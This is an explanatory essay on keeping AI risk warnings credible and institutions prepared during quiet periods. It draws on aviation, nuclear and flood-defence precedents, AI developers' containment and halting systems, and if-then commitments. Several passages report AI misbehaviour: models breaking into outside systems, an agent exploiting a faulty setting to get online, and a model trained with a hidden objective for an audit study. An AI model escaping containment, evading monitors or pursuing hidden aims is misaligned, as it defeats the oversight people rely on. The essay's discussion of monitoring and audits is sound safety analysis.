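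This form suits a changing technology because listeners can accept the warning without believing in any particular date. But nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves trust better than a dated forecast. A speaker can also easily make it impossible to refute, either by raising X each time a system reaches it or by defining X so loosely, as "truly autonomous" for example, that people can keep arguing about whether a system qualifies. The word "possible" also makes the warning hard to refute, since it is compatible with Y never happening.

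To keep their credibility, people who warn repeatedly can define the danger by a published test, replace "possible" with a probability over a stated period, and say how far precautions would lower that probability. A developer can also attach an if-then commitment to the warning, stating what it will do if a specified condition is met.

### A vague warning rewritten

"Advanced AI could soon cause catastrophic cyberattacks" is a typical vague warning. Nobody could ever show that it was wrong, because "advanced", "could", "soon" and "catastrophic" have no fixed meaning. A scorable version might read as follows, with probabilities chosen only for illustration:

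> Suppose that by 31 December 2027 a developer lets anyone download a model that matches Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of exploitation tests. There is then a 25% chance that, within twelve months of the release, an attack carried out mainly by AI will cut off electricity, water or hospital care for at least 100,000 people for a full day. The chance is 10% if utilities and hospitals have had the model for six months before its release. The published findings of the affected country's cybersecurity agency will settle whether AI carried out most of the attack.

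The table compares this forecaster with a sceptic who puts the chance at 2%, assuming that utilities and hospitals had no early access. The penalties are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| What happens | Forecaster's penalty | Sceptic's penalty | Change in the odds between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model by the deadline | none | none | none |
| The model comes out and no such attack follows | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 1.3 to one for the sceptic |
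| The model comes out and such an attack follows | 0.56 | 0.96 | 12.5 to one for the forecaster |

If a year passed after a release without an attack of this size, that would count slightly against the warning. Five such years, each after a different release, would favour the sceptic by nearly four to one if the cases were independent. Such an attack by a weaker model would not affect the score, but it would show that the forecaster had set the threshold too high.

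The new version is more precise, but it leaves out most of what the speaker probably feared. For example, an attack that closed every bank in a country for a week would not count. A forecaster therefore needs several such statements to express a general worry.

### Keeping score in public

Someone who publishes many scorable forecasts builds a record that strangers can check. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% rate of full hits is hard to interpret because the grades don't reflect how likely each event seemed beforehand, and the same rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for near certainties.

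A forecast's grade also depends on how the results are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they found that progress in 2025 had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures. The AI Futures Project (2026) later suggested that one part of the grade was arguably too harsh, because *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Forecasters can misjudge the starting point and still be right about the pace of change, so a fair score would separate the two errors.

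A fair score would also count every forecast, using the probability stated at the time, and compare the result with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue. It would leave out conditional forecasts whose condition was never met, and give less weight to forecasts that all depend on one event. Someone other than the forecaster should rule on doubtful cases.

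The record should also include dangers that struck without a warning. If volcano observatories reported only their alerts, they would leave out 75 of the 194 eruptions.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast AGI by 2027. It judges three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading as well as the essay.

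### Standing down in public

If a warning lapses without explanation, listeners have to guess why. The 2009 task force advised American officials to brief the country after every terrorism alert. William Webster, one of its chairs, said that anyone who wanted to keep an alert in force should have to justify doing so.

Research on other warnings gives this advice some support. LeClerc cites a study in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause, and an analysis of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again. One reason to explain early errors quickly is that, in one of his own experiments, students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

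A retraction should quote the original warning, including its probability. It should say, with evidence, whether the danger was imaginary, real but avoided by luck, or averted. It should also say which precautions people can drop and what would bring the warning back. If no attack followed the release in the example above, the forecaster might write: "We gave a 25% chance of a major attack within a year. None occurred. Investigators found few serious attempts, so we overestimated how many criminals would try, and we now put the chance at 15% for the next such release. Hospitals should keep their offline backups, because the model can still do what we said it could."

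Opponents may quote such a statement as a confession. Institutions can also stand down too early. The task force discussed whether alerts should lapse automatically or only after a stated trigger. Automatic expiry works well for alerts about a plot against a particular event, but poorly for alerts about loss of control over AI, because that danger may grow over time.

### The dispute over confident language

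Some AI safety advocates think it is a mistake to qualify warnings so carefully. They argue that politicians respond to the blunt language of everyday politics, and that heavily qualified warnings will rarely produce urgent action. In their view, overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts, who now matter less than voters and officials. Other advocates expect some warnings to fail whatever anyone does, and want to acknowledge uncertainty so that opponents find it harder to use those failures against the whole field.

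Experts are probably not the only ones who hold failed predictions against people, since American officials used the disappointing launch of GPT-5 against everyone they called a doomer. Experiments have had mixed results on whether probabilities persuade people to act. Bolton and Katok found that people were more likely to abandon their usual choice when given probabilities than when simply told what to do, and advocates want politicians to make that kind of change. But the students in LeClerc's experiment took far fewer precautions against a rare disaster when they saw its probability. Neither experiment involved politicians, who also have to consider what voters will think.

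Advocates can avoid part of the dispute by stating the odds honestly while still pressing their recommendation, as a doctor can insist on a scan while putting the chance of cancer at 5%. This works for measures that impose a light burden, such as testing every frontier model, but not for those that impose a very heavy one, such as a long halt to training. Advocates of very burdensome measures are the most tempted to exaggerate the odds and have the most to lose if they do.

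### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price.

The writer accepted that AI posed a real problem but suspected that old emotional distress was making it feel more desperate than it was. Talk of AI risk seemed like a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that appears to rise forever. The writer also thought that frightening people into action makes sense if a house is burning, but exhausts them if it is sinking over decades. The community had tried this for about twenty years with unclear results, and no longer had a shared picture of a good future to work towards.

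Commenters objected mainly to 2028 as the test date. One said it made no sense for roughly 80% of the registered predictions, because most people with reasonably short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly held the short timeline in *AI 2027*, and by the time of his reply he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Another commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be better, because spending on computing power would probably have slowed by then if AI had not already transformed the world.

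Others objected that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that AGI is further away, but would show little about how dangerous it will be when it comes. One commenter thought most people should do the opposite of what was proposed, relaxing now and working harder as the danger approaches.

The writer replied that a community which can wait ten years before any evidence counts against it may waste a lot of talent and cause a lot of misery, and so asked what people would expect to see by 2028 if distress, not evidence, were driving their alarm. The question is fair, but the replies were mostly about timelines. The proposal has a similar weakness, however, because the writer could not define "basically like it does today". By late 2026, models had broken into companies' systems and were producing important mathematics every week, so few people would call the situation unchanged, but someone determined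 to relax or to panic could still argue about the wording.

A measurable condition for revising timelines would help. If the length of task AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about twentyfold in the 31 months between the post and January 2028. The community could agree to move its timelines later if the growth were less than fourfold. Relaxing about the danger itself would require different evidence, such as experiments in which highly capable models had every opportunity to escape control and did not try.

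## Staying prepared when nothing happens

Even a well-worded warning is useless if the people who hear it no longer know what to do. Institutions struggle to stay prepared through a quiet period because successful safety work has no visible result. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), the psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". When an air traffic controller notices two planes converging and turns one of them, the hour passes without incident. A manager who sees only the uneventful hour might conclude that the airport needs fewer controllers.

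### Organisations that rarely fail

Weick had joined a group at Berkeley that began studying such organisations in the mid-1980s. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names its original members as Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself. The group studied three operations where a disaster was possible on any day but rarely happened: American air traffic control, the Navy's aircraft carriers and the power system of PG&E, a Californian utility.

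In a well-known story from the carriers, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commander diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and praised the seaman at a ceremony on deck the next day. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, lists features that researchers think such organisations share, including leaders who put safety first, backup channels for decisions, constant training, and authority for the people closest to a problem.

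The main objection to this research is that it studied organisations already known to be safe. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) describes high-reliability organisations as having fewer problems than one would expect in such difficult conditions. But researchers who study only safe organisations can't tell which habits made them safe, because unsafe ones may have the same habits. Some good records also owe a lot to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the archives of America's nuclear forces, which had never set off a weapon by accident, and described many close calls in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). PG&E's later record also raises doubts, since one of its power lines started a fire in 2018 that killed 85 people.

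It is also unclear how much such habits would help with AI. A carrier's crew has landed thousands of planes and knows what a safe landing looks like, while AI developers keep changing the systems they are trying to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that running a company very well, with moderate caution, will be enough for superintelligence. He calls even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate".

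The Berkeley research is therefore better as a source of ideas than as proof that they work. Six practices have more direct evidence, some from experiments and some from failures.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge while coming in to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

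The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot or controller sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, phone the sender if they need more detail, remove the names and alert airlines or airports to the hazard. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

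NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives people incidents to learn from in years without crashes, and it keeps them from mistaking a lucky escape for a success. It has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since the system began in 1976, but airlines also got better engines, training and collision alarms over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, because it rises when people become more willing to report their mistakes.

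Reporting most often fails because nobody acts on what it reveals. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that data available to the FAA showed 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they had been much closer.

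OpenAI now has its own reporting procedure. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that any employee may propose an incident for publication, and that the company investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm. If staff disagree about publishing, an internal group of leaders decides. The procedure is useful, but the employer both receives the reports and decides who else hears about them. The FAA avoided this conflict of interest by bringing in NASA. AI companies would gain from sharing near misses, since Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

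### Planted threats

An airport X-ray operator may work for years without seeing a bomb, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Many airports try to counter this with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Operators who raise the alarm learn at once that it was a test, and those who let the bag through learn what they missed. Later experiments by Wolfe's group support the method. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

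Suppose the inspectors at one airport screened a million bags last year and found no real threats. We can't tell from that result how well they search, because if nobody brought a weapon, attentive and inattentive inspectors would both have found none.

Now suppose the airport also planted 200 threats and the inspectors caught 180. Their estimated detection rate, p, is 180/200, or 90%. The standard error, which indicates how far such an estimate typically strays from the true rate, is

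√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 86% and 94%.

The planted threats also make the quiet year informative, because they measure the share of threats that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch 90%, they would miss two real threats only 1% of the time (0.1²), so finding none is good evidence that hardly any came. If they catch only 10%, they would have about a 5% chance of missing 28 real threats (0.9²⁸), so finding none is much weaker evidence.

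An average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. If 150 of the 200 planted threats were guns and 50 were bombs, the inspectors might have caught every gun but only 30 of the bombs. Their detection rate for bombs would then be 60%, with a standard error of 7 points. Managers also need to count the harmless bags the inspectors stop, because someone who stops every bag will catch all 200 threats.

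When planted cases don't work, it is usually because they are easier than real ones or test only part of the job. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover investigators had carried mock bombs and banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-ray images.

AI researchers have tried planting faults in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate, since the standard error on three out of four is about 22 percentage points.

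OpenAI tests its containment in a related way, by having groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains them. This finds weaknesses in the containment, but a developer also needs to know whether its monitors and human reviewers would notice an escape. It can test this by slipping records of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitors and reviewers catch. Models that recognise a test can distort these measurements, and the planted records inevitably resemble misbehaviour that people have already thought of.

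### Drills

Even when monitoring detects a problem quickly, the response can be slow. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the company took two and a half hours to stop the agent, as *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) also reports.

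In a drill, staff rehearse the whole response, preferably without notice. Someone times each step, and managers correct what went wrong. Drills help staff keep skills they rarely use and help the institution retain knowledge when people leave. They also reveal equipment that has stopped working without anyone noticing, such as a village's rusted sluice gate.

There is good evidence that skills need frequent practice. In a 2019 randomised trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise resuscitation at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58% of those who practised monthly could do it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Evidence from real disasters is mostly anecdotal. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, Morgan Stanley's head of security, Rick Rescorla, made the firm's staff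 there practise evacuating every few months. Nearly all of the roughly 2,700 employees there survived the 2001 attacks.

A drill achieves little if nobody acts on its lessons. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew up 22 lessons. By June 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading, it had fully dealt with eight of them, according to the National Audit Office.

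OpenAI has since built a better means of stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work models do across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Their output also halts if the system itself goes down. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to reach that decision, so a useful drill would start with a planted alarm in the middle of the night and measure how long staff took to notice it, agree that it was serious and order the halt.

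A company can also practice pausing development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had forced the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

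Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's 14-day training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the delay as AI took over more of the research, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These results are uncertain and come from the group's own model. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique, and the practice may be worth more than the few days gained, because a company that has never held back a model will have to work out how to do so when it matters most.

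### Outside inspection

People who work somewhere for years tend to compare this year's standards with last year's, so an outsider who has seen other workplaces is more likely to notice that the standards have been low all along.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, spend up to two weeks watching people work, and grade what they see. The grades are confidential, but INPO has shown them to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

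In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why competitors accepted this. After Three Mile Island, utilities knew that another serious accident anywhere could close all their reactors. The number of unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the government also tightened its own rules during those years.

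Inspectors can become used to a plant too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years while INPO and federal inspectors were visiting the plant.

Outside reviews of AI companies are newer and less regular. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and published the reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee. During a long quiet period, an evaluator who stays should be more useful than one who visits briefly before each launch, because the one who stays can watch standards change.

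Other companies have made similar promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

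INPO is also an example of an industry policing itself, so self-policing alone is not a reason to dismiss the accord. But the incentives are different. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant that shut down for repairs did not lose its customers to another utility. AI developers compete for the same customers, and so far an accident at one company has not shut down the others.

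### Money committed for years ahead

Safety budgets that are renewed every year have to compete each time with something more urgent. A government can avoid this by committing the money in law for a long period, and a donor can avoid it by creating an endowment.

The Netherlands has stayed prepared for floods. After a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the Dutch began decades of work on their sea defences. No sea flood on that scale has struck the country since. A law in force since 2012 provides for a Delta Fund, which sets out spending on flood protection more than a decade ahead. The managers of the defences must also check them against legal standards at least every twelve years. New Orleans spent much of the same period waiting for levees that the federal government kept postponing. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch have far more to lose from the sea than Americans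 do as a whole, and would probably have spent more under any system.

Long-term funding commitments can fail when the money is diverted to other uses. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks over the next ten years, to assure drug companies that they would have a buyer. Congress later moved part of the money to other health programmes. After the ten years ended, it went back to setting the amount each year.

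Most AI safety funding has no such protection, and much of it depends on the value of technology companies. A donor who wanted safety research to survive an AI winter could fund five or ten years of it at once and invest the money outside the technology industry.

Developers could also tie safety spending to the activity that creates the danger. OpenAI comes close to this. It monitors everything its frontier models produce in research and internal use, so the cost rises with how much work the models do.

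### If-then commitments

A manager who has to decide whether a danger is serious enough to stop work will usually find reasons to continue. An if-then commitment lets the institution decide at a calmer time which warning sign will require action. It also saves effort, because the institution can put off a burdensome precaution until that sign appears.

American bank law has a well-tested example. In the 1980s regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses much larger. A 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank when its capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below fixed levels. If capital falls to 2% of the bank's assets, they generally have 90 days to close it. The rule removed much of the temptation to wait. But in 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,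 found that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis. Capital usually falls only after a bank is in trouble, so the restrictions came too late.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar rule. If a model reaches a threshold called Critical, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

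The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* presents the slowdown as a real effect of the framework, but expresses doubt that it will last under commercial pressure. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, and the company cited both the break-in and the cyber risk as reasons for slowing down. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would have been enough without a recent incident.

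A promise made by one company is vulnerable to what its rivals do. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce the change and check that it does not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. Shared thresholds would help, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants developers to agree on some. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

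Safety cases reverse the usual order of an if-then commitment by requiring developers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe before they begin or continue it, rather than letting them carry on until someone finds a problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

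Even in aviation, a long period without accidents can undermine a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

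### What a company can drop

| Measure in late 2026 | Who adopted it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training without internet access, with repeated attempts to break out | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Central system for halting models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Safety reviews before staff use and before release | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Six-week training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
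| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Audits and board oversight under the White House accord | Six companies | Each company |
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | California, New York and Illinois | State legislators, unless Congress or a court overrides them |

Almost everything new in this table is voluntary. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalise them over time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November document that sets out most of the company's measures, likewise describes its own practice. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

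The binding duties come mainly from the states and the European Union. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI was earning that much about every half hour in 2025. A company may weaken or withdraw the promises in its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

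SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the summer's most alarming incident, the break-in by OpenAI's models. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law is therefore better at collecting reports of accidents than of near misses, even though near misses provide most of the lessons available in a quiet period.

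The gap may close. In August OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November, but these steps do not yet impose any obligations.

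### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and businesses needed that long to adapt. They expect AI's effects to be slow for the same reason, and they doubt that superintelligence beyond human control is a useful basis for policy.

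They would put most effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever the cause. They argue that making a model refuse to write fraudulent emails is unreliable because the model has no access to the sender's intent, whereas a good email filter stops such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. Similarly, a hospital that can run on paper for a week has some protection against AI hackers, human hackers and power cuts. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes everyone depend on those companies never making a mistake.

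Resilience is easier to defend in a quiet period than monitoring for a single catastrophe, because a monitoring unit has nothing to show for its work until the catastrophe comes. Hospitals often suffer ordinary power cuts and thefts, so their backup systems get regular use, and the managers of those systems can point to the results when somebody proposes to cut the budget.

Some harms, however, may leave no chance to recover. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but a society that had permanently lost control of its most capable AI systems could not do better next time. Slow adoption also protects less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest if the danger arises before a product reaches anyone, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. In some ways, developers use models more ambitiously in research than customers do. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together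 on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

Institutions can act before either side wins the whole argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and people who fear loss of control should want hospitals that can survive a cyberattack. The two sides disagree about expensive measures, such as a long halt to training, that make sense only if AI can do unrecoverable harm. General resilience is no substitute for those measures, and their advocates have to show that this particular danger is real.

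### When a rule should end

Precautions take time and effort every day, including the days when they prevent nothing. American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes in 2006, almost five years after a man tried to blow up a plane with explosives hidden in his. Most passengers had to keep doing it until July 2025. If this took each person thirty seconds, 800 million passengers a year lost about 6.7 million hours. Officials may have been right to require it at first, but the rule set no date when anyone had to review whether it was still worth the time.

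Precautions against AI risk can slow medical research, which Amodei gives as a reason for not stopping development, and they take computing power that developers could have used for something else. Elaborate rules can also favour large companies, which can afford a compliance department. Staff who have to follow pointless precautions may also take the useful ones less seriously.

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, can be dangerous in a quiet period. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the programme that protected some 3,200 American chemical plants from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce its standards, although nobody had found that the threat had diminished.

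Whether a rule continues or lapses when nobody acts should depend on which mistake would be worse, keeping a rule that isn't needed or losing one that is. A light precaution, such as reporting incidents, should continue unless a review finds that it is useless. A heavy restriction, such as a ban on training, should lapse unless its supporters can produce new evidence for it. In both cases the law can require a review by a certain date and state in advance what evidence will count. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to learn from experience and strengthen rules as capabilities grow. To learn from experience, governments also need a way to loosen rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

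Suppose a regulator makes developers wait 14 days before they use a new frontier model in research, and has outside testers examine it during the wait. The requirement might end if the testers rarely find a serious fault that the developer had missed. If they examine 30 models and find no such fault, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3/30, or 10%, of models have one.

But that assumes the testers would have found every fault. If they catch 90% of the faults that the regulator plants, the upper bound rises slightly, to 3/(30 × 0.9), or 11%. If they catch only 10%, it rises to 3/(30 × 0.1), or 100%, and thirty clean results are no reason to relax. The regulator should pay for planted faults from the beginning, so that it knows how much weight to give the clean record at the review.
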